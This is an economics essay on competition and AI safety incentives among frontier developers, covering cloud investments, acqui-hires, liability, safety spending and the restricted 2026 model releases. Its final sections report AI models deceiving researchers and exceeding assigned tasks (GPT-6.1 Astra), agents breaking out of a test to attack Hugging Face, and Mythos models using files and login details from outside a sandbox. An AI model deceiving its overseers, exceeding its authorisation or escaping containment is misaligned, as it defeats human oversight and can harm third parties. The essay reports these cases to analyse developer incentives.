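Cloud companies paid for much of the early research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra put Microsoft's funding of OpenAI at close to $14 billion by late 2024, and Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff wrote that the cloud companies had received equity or a share of the developers' future revenue, along with some rights of consultation and control, and that the developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds.

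This requirement makes a stake cheaper for a cloud company than for anyone else. If the company invests $100 million, gets $60 million back in cloud fees and spends $42 million providing the service, the stake costs it a net $82 million. An ordinary investor would pay the full $100 million.

The staff warned that the partnerships could make it expensive for developers to switch cloud providers, restrict other firms' access to computing and talent, and give the investors confidential information. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Britain's competition authority had similar concerns about more than 90 interconnected partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, according to *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025).

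The ties have since loosened. Customers can now use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's, and Anthropic sells through all three large clouds. The investments probably increased innovation overall, because without them OpenAI and Anthropic would have struggled to pay for frontier training and Google would have had fewer serious rivals. Their main drawback is that they weaken the incentive to compete, because a company that owns a tenth of its rival bears a tenth of any loss it inflicts on that rival.

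### Acquisitions and hiring deals

Start-ups often plan to sell themselves to a larger company. In the numerical example, the start-up that cuts costs to 1 would earn 11.1 by competing, but the monopolist would pay up to 14.8 for the invention, so both would gain from a sale at 13.

| | Price | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes the invention | 6 | 8 |
| The start-up sells it to the monopolist | 5.5 | 10.1 |
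| The start-up competes | 4.3 | 16.1 |

If the research costs 10, the start-up would do it even without the prospect of a sale, so the sale leaves customers worse off by 6. If the research costs 12, the start-up would do it only in the hope of selling, so banning the sale would leave customers worse off by 2.1.

Large companies have increasingly hired a start-up's leading staff and licensed its technology instead of buying the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in 2024. Google did the same with Windsurf in 2025, for a reported $2.4 billion, after OpenAI tried and failed to buy the company. Nvidia hired Groq's chief executive and key engineers through a $20 billion deal in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*. Nvidia also agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence from Poolside, a coding start-up, as Jolyen reports in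 *Jensen Huang’s Resignation Raises Questions Over Nvidia’s Open AI Strategy*.

Under American rules, a company must notify the authorities before most large acquisitions, but generally not before it takes a non-exclusive licence or offers people jobs. A hiring deal can therefore remove a competitor before the authorities review it. Other companies can still license the technology, but the start-up may no longer have the people to improve it. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring from Inflection counted as a merger, but found no serious threat to competition and allowed it.

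Some of these start-ups might have failed anyway. Inflection's staff, for example, may have achieved more at Microsoft than they would have on their own. Groq is more worrying, because its chips competed with those of the company that hired its engineers.

### What the pace of releases shows

Developers release new models very often. According to Korinek and Vipra, the four top-ranked developers in November 2024 had all released or updated their best model in the previous three months. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times in under 20 months, making it more than three times as fast and cutting the cost of output by 92%. Several of those updates came shortly after a rival had taken first place in a popular ranking.

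The number of releases is good evidence that the leading developers are not behaving like Arrow's secure monopolist. They keep replacing their own products, and the timing suggests that rivals are pushing them to do it. But some of the improvement comes from spending more on compute, and a count of releases can't separate that from improvement due to better ideas.

Frequent releases can also burden customers. OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5 from its paid service for developers on 11 December 2026, 16 months after releasing it, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Versions that customers have adapted for their own use will stop working that day. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini is more capable but costs four times as much for input. OpenAI also sells a cheaper model that may be good enough.

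The record offers no comparison with a market with more or fewer developers. Ten frontier developers might have produced more varied models, or they might have split the same customers and each earned too little to pay for training. The record also covers only the companies that train models, so it would omit a start-up that abandoned a legal research tool because it feared losing access to Claude.

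## Why developers may spend too little on safety even without market power

Even if many developers sold frontier models at cost and none had any power over prices, each might still spend too little on safety. Each would compare the cost of a safeguard with its own gains in sales, reputation and avoided lawsuits, but much of the benefit could go to other people.

For example, suppose a model causes $100 million of expected harm a year if its developer spends $1 million on safety, and each doubling of that spending halves the harm. Spending $10 million would reduce the harm to $10 million and minimize the total cost, at $20 million. A developer that bears a quarter of the harm would spend only $5 million, and one that bears 1% would spend $1 million. The share a developer bears depends on the kind of safety.

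### Reliability that buyers can see

A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts soon notices how often the model gets a clause wrong. If one summary in a hundred contains an error that takes $20 of a lawyer's time to fix, errors cost the firm 20 cents per summary. A developer that halves the error rate saves the firm 10 cents per summary and can charge up to that much more. It will make the improvement if it costs less than 10 cents per summary, which is also when the improvement is worth making. Spending is at the right level when the last dollar spent saves buyers a dollar, and competition pushes developers towards that level because those that spend less lose customers.

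Developers often sell to businesses rather than directly to the people their AI might harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the developer's doesn't. Both can pay for extra safety training. Training by the developer improves every agency's chatbot, while training by an agency improves only that agency's chatbot.

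In this model, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The developer may spend too little, because it pays for safety training before it negotiates fees, so the agencies can keep part of the benefit. If the training costs $6 million and saves the agencies $10 million, and the two sides split the saving equally, the developer gets back only $5 million, so it won't do the training.

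Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophes. For these errors, reputation and demanding business customers probably close most of the shortfall in safety spending. Agreeing on fees before training starts could close much of the rest.

### Safety that buyers cannot check

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that good products can be driven out of a market when buyers can't judge quality. His example was used cars, but a hospital choosing an AI model can have the same problem. Suppose the hospital would pay $10 per thousand answers for a model that never leaks patients' records and $4 for one that sometimes does. The secure model costs $8 to supply and the leaky one $3. If the hospital could tell them apart, it would buy the secure model at cost and gain $2, rather than $1 from the leaky one.

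If a hospital can't tell secure models from leaky ones, and half the models on sale are secure, it will pay at most $7 for either. The secure model's developer would lose money at that price, so it withdraws the model. The hospital then assumes that any model still on sale leaks, and pays no more than $4.

A developer chooses how safe to make its model, whereas the owner of a used car is mostly stuck with its faults. In this example, skipping the security work saves the developer $5 per thousand answers and loses no customers. The developer should spend on safety until the last dollar is worth just a dollar to buyers who know what they are getting, but it stops earlier, when buyers no longer notice the improvement.

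Testing can help, but it is expensive when failures are rare. To be 95% sure that a model fails less than once in a million answers, a customer needs about three million answers without a failure. Having Astra summarise a contract costs 16 cents, so a test with three million summaries would cost $480,000, and the customer would have to repeat it for every new version. Few customers would find this worthwhile alone, though many could benefit from one shared test. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recommends treating the infrastructure for checking AI systems as a public good for a similar reason. It warns that companies using unchecked AI agents keep the gains while the rest of society shares the risk.

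Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators about the same access as the company's own risk assessors. The evaluators would verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. Customers who trust the evaluators would then have information they can't get by testing the product.

Reputation can also substitute for testing if failures eventually come to light. Suppose skipping a safeguard saves a developer $50 million a year, and exposure would cost it $1 billion in future profit. The developer will keep the safeguard if the chance of exposure is above 5% a year. Reputation should therefore be enough to prevent a fault that customers meet every week, but not one that appears once in fifty years. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler pointed out in 1981 that reputation also depends on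 a price above cost. A developer that earns no profit on its sales loses little when customers leave, so reputation may protect buyers least where competition has removed market power.

### Harm to people who never bought the model

A hospital that uses a model wants to protect its own patients' records. A criminal who uses a model to break into the hospital's computers wants fewer safeguards, and an honest customer gains nothing from a refusal that protects strangers. A developer spends the right amount on safety when the last dollar prevents a dollar of expected harm to everyone. But the developer counts only the harm that costs it money through lawsuits, fines or lost sales, so it may spend too little.

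The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace to its source. One of its examples is sexual imagery that a user makes with AI without the victim's consent. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm but had no part in choosing the model.

The future victims of a cyberattack can't easily pay a developer for more safety, in the way a factory's neighbour might pay for quieter machines, because they don't know who they are and there may be millions of them. Reputation gives developers some incentive to spend on safety, because a public scandal can embarrass their business customers, but this incentive is weaker than when customers are protecting themselves.

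If courts could make a developer pay for all the harm its model caused, the developer would have the right incentive to spend on safety, at least for harms it could afford to pay for.

### Harm larger than the developer can pay for

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to compensate its victims in full. In 1986, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed how this affects safety. Suppose a company worth $100 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $1 billion, while society's is $100 billion.

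A safeguard that halves the probability of a catastrophe is worth $50 billion to society but only $0.5 billion to the company, so the company would not pay $2 billion for it. A safeguard that reduces the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion is worth $90 billion to society but nothing to the company, which would be bankrupt either way. Liability therefore gives the company some reason to make a catastrophe less likely, but no reason to reduce the harm unless the company could survive the smaller catastrophe.

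Developers have more at stake as they become more valuable. If a company worth $1 trillion would expect to lose $10 billion, a start-up worth $1 billion with an equally dangerous model would expect to lose only $10 million.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the idea to frontier AI, cites strong evidence that being judgment-proof affects how companies behave. The evidence concerns environmental damage, but the same reasoning applies to any company that can cause more harm than it can pay for.

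### Whether developers would protect themselves

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the people who run AI companies, so they have a reason to prevent it even if no court could hold them to account.

Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of her company and would pay $10 million to avoid a 1% chance of dying. Lowering the risk of extinction by half a percentage point is then worth $5 million to her. If a safeguard that does this costs the company $200 million, her share is $2 million, and she approves it. If it costs $2 billion, her share is $20 million, and she would reject it if she considered only herself. At $10 million a life, a common figure in American safety policy, the safeguard is worth about $17 trillion to the US population alone.

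Self-interest thus gives executives enough reason to pay for cheap safeguards against large risks to everyone. Most executives also care about their families and other people, which would justify some of the more expensive safeguards. But the argument from self-interest doesn't apply to ordinary harm to outsiders, because a break-in at a distant hospital, for example, poses no danger to the chief executive.

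It also depends on how well she judges the risk. People who think the danger is small are presumably more willing to build frontier models. Some may hope that AI will extend their own lives, and the economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites his earlier finding that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. And if a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, holding back protects her much less.

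### Safety research that rivals can copy

Some safety work produces knowledge that any developer can use, such as a method for detecting when a model is lying. Once its inventor publishes it, the method is a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little safety because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, since a lower risk of catastrophe benefits people everywhere.

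The right level of spending on a public good depends on the sum of everyone's benefits. Suppose the lie-detection method costs $30 million to develop. It would reduce expected losses by $10 million for each of five developers and by $200 million for everyone else combined, for a total benefit of $250 million. No developer would pay for it alone. The five could gain by sharing the cost, but each would do better if the other four paid.

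One large beneficiary can partly solve this problem. If the method saved one developer $40 million, that developer would pay the $30 million, and the others would benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the most powerful countries might provide AI safety in this way, though they warn that countries acting separately may also push each other into a race. Even in a privileged group, the developer would still turn down a method that cost $50 million, however much it was worth to everyone else.

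A developer that kept a safety discovery secret would gain an advantage over its rivals. But the rivals' models would stay as dangerous as before unless the rivals paid to make the same discovery themselves.

Some safety research pays for itself because it also improves the product. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, to teach models both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions. They will fund this kind of work without encouragement. They have much less reason to fund research that only makes a rare disaster less likely, and this is where the shortfall in safety spending is largest. When safety research also improves the product, developers may be reluctant to share it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that publishing a safety method can spread dangerous capabilities if the same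 method makes models more powerful.

### Jones's estimate of how much society should spend

Jones asks how much society should spend to lower the risk that AI kills everyone. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

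His baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and investing a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If society spends a share x of its income throughout the ten years, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the initial risk, φ is the removable fraction, and α measures how well the spending works. Jones calculates that the best share is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only the lives of people alive today. Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range of answers.

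| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the calculation 10 million times with random assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

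These percentages look too high for the risks Jones assumes. Paying 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years would cost each person about $134,000, but the resulting fall in risk, a third of a percentage point, is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equations appear to include ten years of spending in the fall in risk but only one year in the cost. If both covered ten years, the best level of spending would be zero in the baseline and 15.8% at an initial risk of 10%. He cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so a risk that high is not a fringe view, though a survey of opinions is weak evidence of the true risk.

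Spending 1% of American GDP on safety for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. That would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk, but nobody knows whether it would.

Jones was at Stanford when he wrote the paper. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim lists him and Anton Korinek among the economists who had left universities by June 2026 to join the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind.

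### What donors, governments and developers spend

Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who analysed databases of grants, estimated that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. His *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an earlier estimate of about $9 million for 2017. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times article, compares the 2024 figure with one per cent of American GDP, which is about $300 billion.

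Funding has since grown quickly. The amounts listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the money in both years comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Many of the amounts are best guesses, and the list counts some grants twice.

The list also leaves out governments and most of AI companies' own spending. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and safety start-ups have raised about $268 million from venture capitalists. These investors expect a profit, so their money probably goes more to safety products that customers will buy than to research that anyone can copy.

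The best public figure for the companies comes from Anthropic. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. Anthropic classified work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally, which lowers the figure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cautioned that safety research generally needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's whole effort. If OpenAI had devoted to safety 6% of the roughly $8 billion it spent on research computing in 2025, that would have been about $480 million, almost as much as all the listed donors gave.

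Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, mentions two more ambitious targets. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. This amount was fixed, and if a developer's computing power triples every year, a fifth of its 2023 total is less than 1% of its 2026 total.

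Total spending on safety is therefore uncertain, but even $10 billion a year would be only a thirtieth of $300 billion. The full $300 billion might not be well spent, however. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 people working on AI safety, and although a commenter thought it had missed dozens of organisations, a field of that size couldn't quickly put that much money to use.

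Whether safety is underprovided depends on what more spending would achieve. Donors expect to give $1.8 billion in 2026, about $5 for each American. At $10 million per life, spending another $1.8 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in two million. If the risk is near 1%, the extra spending would need to remove only about one part in 19,000 of that risk. That seems easy to achieve, so current spending is probably too small, even though the ideal amount is unknown.

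Safety research competes with customers and capability research for the same chips, so more money would not remove every obstacle. Gan models a developer that starts by giving 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety lowers that chance to 51%. Customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would have received over 18 months. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The probabilities are assumptions, not forecasts. A developer that made this change alone would give up revenue from its customers, while nearly all of the benefit would go to people who pay it nothing.

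## What a single dominant developer would do about safety

A single dominant developer could pay for a safeguard without losing customers to a cheaper, less careful rival. It would still compare the cost with its own gain, which depends on who benefits from the safeguard and how much they will pay.

### Safety that buyers will pay for

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analyzed how a monopolist chooses the quality of its product. If the seller charges everyone the same price, it can raise that price for higher quality only by as much as its least keen buyers will accept. Its choice of quality therefore depends on these marginal buyers, whereas the value of quality to society depends on the average buyer.

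Suppose 100 hospitals would each pay $10 for a model, or $14 if it had a safeguard that kept patients' records private. Another 200 customers, all tutoring companies, would each pay $6 either way. Each customer costs $2 to supply, or $3 with the safeguard. Without the safeguard, the developer charges $6 and earns $1,200. With it, the developer would earn $900 at the same price, or $1,100 by charging $14 and selling only to the hospitals. The developer therefore leaves out the safeguard, even though it is worth $400 to the hospitals and would cost $300 to provide to all 300 customers.

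A monopolist can also provide too much quality. Suppose 100 software companies would each pay up to $8 for a developer's model and don't care about privacy, while 100 hospitals would each pay up to $6, or $7.50 if the developer adds a privacy safeguard that costs $200 in total. Adding the safeguard lets the developer raise its price from $6 to $7.50 without losing customers, which increases revenue by $300 and profit by $100. But the safeguard costs $50 more than the $150 it is worth to the hospitals, and the software companies get no benefit from it.

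Frontier AI may be closer to the second case for some kinds of safety. If the customers still hesitating are mostly banks and hospitals that worry about leaks and errors, a monopolist has a strong reason to reassure them. A regulator would struggle to tell whether this is the case, because prices don't reveal how much the keener buyers value quality (Spence 1975, *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*). The regulator would have to find out the average value in some other way.

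Selling two versions can solve part of the problem. In the first example, the developer could sell the private version to hospitals for just under $10 and the ordinary one to tutoring companies for $6, earning almost $1,500. Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* analyses how a monopolist designs a range of qualities for different types of buyer.

All these buyers are paying to protect themselves. *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing* (Amir, Gama and Maret, 2019) applies Spence's approach to green products, where buyers' willingness to pay gives the seller a reason to pollute less. Some companies might similarly pay more for a model that criminals can't misuse, but most of the benefit would go to people outside those companies.

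### When a monopoly price reduces harm

A monopolist can reduce harm to outsiders without meaning to, because it sells less. The economist James Buchanan made this point in 1969 in an argument about corrective taxes. Suppose each unit sold in the market in the numerical example does 4 of harm to outsiders, for example by helping fraudsters write convincing emails. Each unit costs society 6, which is 2 to supply plus 4 in harm, so only the four units that buyers value above 6 are worth selling.

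The monopolist charges 6 and sells four units. The monopolist and its customers gain 24, outsiders lose 16, and total welfare is 8. Under competition, sellers supply eight units at a price of 2, and the harm of 32 equals the gain, so total welfare is zero. The table leaves out training costs.

| Harm per unit | Best quantity | Best possible welfare | Welfare under monopoly (4 units) | Welfare under competition (8 units) |
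|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −16 |

With a harm of 2, the monopolist sells too little, and welfare is the same as under competition. With a harm of 6, it sells too much, though competitive sellers would do far more damage. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Market Structure and Externalities* gives the general rule that a competitive market always produces too much of the harm, while a less competitive one may produce too much or too little.

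Buchanan concluded that a tax equal to the harm, which works under competition, can reduce welfare under monopoly. In the numerical market, if the harm is 4, a tax of 4 would lead the monopolist to charge 8 and sell two units, so welfare would fall from 8 to 6. Goel and Hsieh (1997) showed that such a tax can still raise welfare if market power distorts the market only a little. In the numerical market, it also raises welfare when the harm is large. If the harm is 6, a tax of 6 raises welfare from 0 to 1.5.

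The calculation assumes that every unit does the same harm, which is unlikely for AI. A price of 6 will turn away a clinic that values a summary at 5, but not a criminal who expects to steal thousands. If all the harm came from buyers who valued the model above 6, the monopoly price would prevent none of it and would still cause a deadweight loss of 8. Some dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control during training, don't depend on sales.

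### Why the monopolist may refuse a safeguard

A developer can also make each unit less harmful. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 per unit and cuts the harm per unit from 4 to 1. A monopolist that adopted it would charge 6.5 and sell 3.5 units. Welfare would rise from 8 to 14.9, but profit would fall from 16 to 12.25, so a monopolist that pays for none of the harm will not adopt the safeguard.

Competitive sellers would also decline to use the safeguard, because any seller that added 1 to its price would lose its customers. If all of them had to use it, welfare would be 17.5, which is higher than under monopoly because the remaining harm is too small to justify the monopolist's high price. In this example, the safeguard does much more good than the monopolist's lower sales.

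Making sellers pay for part of the harm would work equally well in both markets. The safeguard costs 1 per unit and prevents 3 of harm, so a seller that bears more than a third of the harm saves more than it spends, however many sellers there are.

A single dominant developer has more reason to invest in safety work when that work has a fixed cost. None of the five developers in the earlier example would pay $30 million on its own for the lie-detection method. A single company with all their business would save $50 million by using it, so it would pay. The effect of reputation is less clear, because a monopolist has more future profit to lose in a scandal, but its customers have no other developer to switch to.

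### How much risk a monopolist would accept

A developer also has to decide when a model is safe enough to release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) begins with a monopolist facing this decision. A safe model earns the developer a profit of 1 and gives its customers a benefit of C. An unsafe model causes harm of D, of which the developer is liable for L. The developer knows only the probability, λ, that its model is unsafe.

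If the developer has to decide once and can't test the model, its expected profit is (1 − λ) − λL. This is positive when

λ < 1/(1 + L)

Society's expected gain is (1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD, which is positive when

λ < (1 + C)/(1 + C + D)

The two limits are the same when 1 + C + D = (1 + C)(1 + L), or L = D/(1 + C).

Suppose D is 100, C is 1 and L is 10. The developer will release a model with a risk of up to 1/11, or 9.1%, while society would accept a risk of only 2/102, or 2.0%. The two limits would match if the developer's liability were 50.

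That is half of the harm, because the developer receives only half of the benefit from a safe model. If it had to pay the full 100, it would withhold models with a risk between 1.0% and 2.0%, which society would want it to release. The right liability therefore depends on how much customers gain. In the numerical market, they gain 8 and the monopolist earns 16, so the monopolist should pay two-thirds of the harm. If customers gained nine times as much as the developer, the right liability would be 10. Nobody knows C or D precisely for a frontier model, and no developer can pay more than it is worth.

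A dominant developer may be more cautious than a newcomer because it can keep selling its existing model. If a new model would add only 0.2 to its profit, the same formula gives a limit of 2.0% instead of 9.1%. But society would also gain less from the new model. If customers gained 0.2 as well, society's limit would be 0.4%, so the developer would still accept about five times that much risk.

The full version of Choi and colleagues' monopoly model has two periods. The developer can release the model immediately, or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. Releasing it reveals whether it is safe, and the developer can withdraw an unsafe model after one period of harm. A safe model always passes the test, but an unsafe one may pass too. Suppose the test catches 80% of unsafe models and both periods count equally. With the same values of D, C and L, the best decisions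 are as follows.

| Decision | Range of risk for the developer | Range of risk for society |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | below 11.1% | below 2.4% |
| Test first, and release if the model passes | 11.1% to 33.3% | 2.4% to 9.1% |
| Never release | above 33.3% | above 9.1% |

At a risk of 5%, the developer would skip a test that society would want. At 20%, it would test the model and release it if it passed, although a risk of 4.8% would remain. With a liability of 50, the developer would again make the same decisions as society.

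If the test caught fewer than half of the unsafe models, neither the developer nor society would use it, because releasing the model would be a better way to learn whether it was safe. This holds only if the developer can withdraw the model before it does lasting damage. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a flaw in any model may stay hidden for years.

Choi and colleagues take the risk as given, so they don't work out how much a monopolist would spend on reducing it. But in their model, a developer that bears too little of the harm releases too early even without a rival. A rival adds another reason to release early, because the developer then also fears being late to market.

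### When everyone relies on the same model

Dominance also affects how far the damage spreads when a model fails. Choi and colleagues describe the danger of a single point of failure, a component whose malfunction can disrupt a whole system. If banks, hospitals and government agencies all relied on one model, a flaw in it could disrupt them all at once or give attackers a way into all of them.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to manage admissions, and each model has a 1% chance a year of a fault that stops it working. On average, ten hospitals a year lose their system, whether they all use one model or are split equally among ten. With ten models, a fault in one affects 100 hospitals. Other hospitals can take their patients, so the harm might be $1 million per affected hospital. If all 1,000 use the same model, a fault leaves the patients with nowhere to go, and the harm might be $10 million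 per hospital.

The expected harm is then $100 million a year with one model and about $10 million with ten. A single model would have to be about ten times as reliable to be as safe as the ten.

A monopolist might achieve this, since it could spend more on its one model and a single repair would reach every hospital. But it may not have enough reason to, because if it loses the same fees per failed hospital whether hospitals fail alone or together, it has no reason to account for the extra harm of their failing together.

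Having several models helps less if they share flaws. Developers use similar methods, and some build on the same underlying models. Suppose each of two models has a 1% chance of being unsafe. Choi and colleagues' formula gives a 0.01% chance that both are unsafe if the risks are independent, but about 0.5% if their correlation is one-half.

Customers also have to be able to switch when their usual model fails. Demirer and colleagues found that even Microsoft's cloud customers that used several models mostly relied on one, so many may never have tried a replacement on their full workload.

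### Models withheld or restricted in 2026

No developer has a monopoly on frontier models, but Anthropic and OpenAI both kept capable models from most customers in 2026. Either company might have done this to prevent harm, to make more money, or both.

Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos Preview only with security partners, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). It has since paired each restricted Mythos model with a Fable model for general use. When a customer asks Fable for help with a high-risk hacking task or most kinds of biology research, an older Opus model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says it can offer Fable to everyone because the model has safeguards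 against misuse.

In August, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra might have reached the level it calls Critical, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. It released Astra in September, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* describes the company's Daybreak programme for approved organisations. One tier offers general models for defensive work, and the other offers specialised models for finding and confirming flaws.

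OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later.

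The decision on GPT-6.1 is weak evidence that OpenAI would give up profit to protect outsiders. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the company had a commercial reason to wait. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra money an improved model would have earned in those two months.

### How to tell caution from market power

Mussa and Rosen's monopolist might also sell a restricted version of a product, but to make more money rather than for safety. Outsiders can at least partly observe four things that may help them tell the two motives apart.

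| What to look at | If the motive is caution | If the motive is profit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is excluded | People who might misuse the model or whom the developer can't check | Rivals and customers who would pay little |
| Price of the full version | Close to that of the restricted version | Higher |
| The developer's own use | Limited if the model is also dangerous inside the company | Unrestricted |
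| When rivals catch up | Restrictions remain if they still prevent harm | Restrictions end when they no longer pay |

Anthropic's choice of customers for Mythos 5.2 is mostly consistent with caution. Organisations doing general software work can't get the model, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but they lose little, because Fable performs the same as Mythos outside cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic also loosened Fable's restrictions, and in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. A company that wanted to push customers towards Mythos would have had little reason to do this.

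One route to Mythos looks more commercial. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it through Claude Security without joining the cybersecurity verification programme, so a contract can partly replace vetting. But Claude Security only scans code for flaws and tracks repairs, which leaves less room for misuse than direct access to the model.

OpenAI's Daybreak partners include the security companies CrowdStrike, Sophos and Cloudflare, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Restrictions can still exclude people who need a model for defence. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, whose staff couldn't use frontier models to respond. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told ITPro that Daybreak's more widely available tier would close this gap.

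Prices are stronger evidence of caution. If security companies valued Mythos at 12 and Fable at 8, a profit-seeking monopolist could charge them up to 12 for Mythos. Anthropic charges the same price per token for both. If a chip shortage were why it limits access to Mythos, it would also have reason to charge more. It also doesn't seem to have used the restriction to keep Fable's price up. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimates that typical work would cost 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5.

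In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised use of its cybersecurity models, training and other support for organisations that protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. This may be caution or generosity, but companies also subsidise customers they hope to charge later. The prices OpenAI sets when the subsidies end will be better evidence of its motives.

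A developer's use of its own model is evidence about only some dangers. If the danger is that criminals will misuse the model, the developer can reasonably use it while refusing to sell it. If the danger is that the model will ignore its instructions, vetting customers does little to help. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and counted how often they used files or login details from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A model that behaves like Mythos 5 could be dangerous even if only Anthropic's staff used it.

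OpenAI did limit its own use. In August it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stronger security controls. It later paused training of its most capable models and, as Bloomberg reported, resumed only after cutting off their internet access. A company withholding a model mainly to speed up its own research would have wanted to avoid both pauses.

A developer's behavior is harder to interpret once rivals catch up, because a cautious company might also relax its restrictions. Refusing criminals protects fewer people when they can get the same help elsewhere. The clearest evidence of caution would be a developer keeping its restrictions while losing customers to a less careful rival. Anthropic and OpenAI have not really faced this choice, since both restrict their strongest cybersecurity tools.

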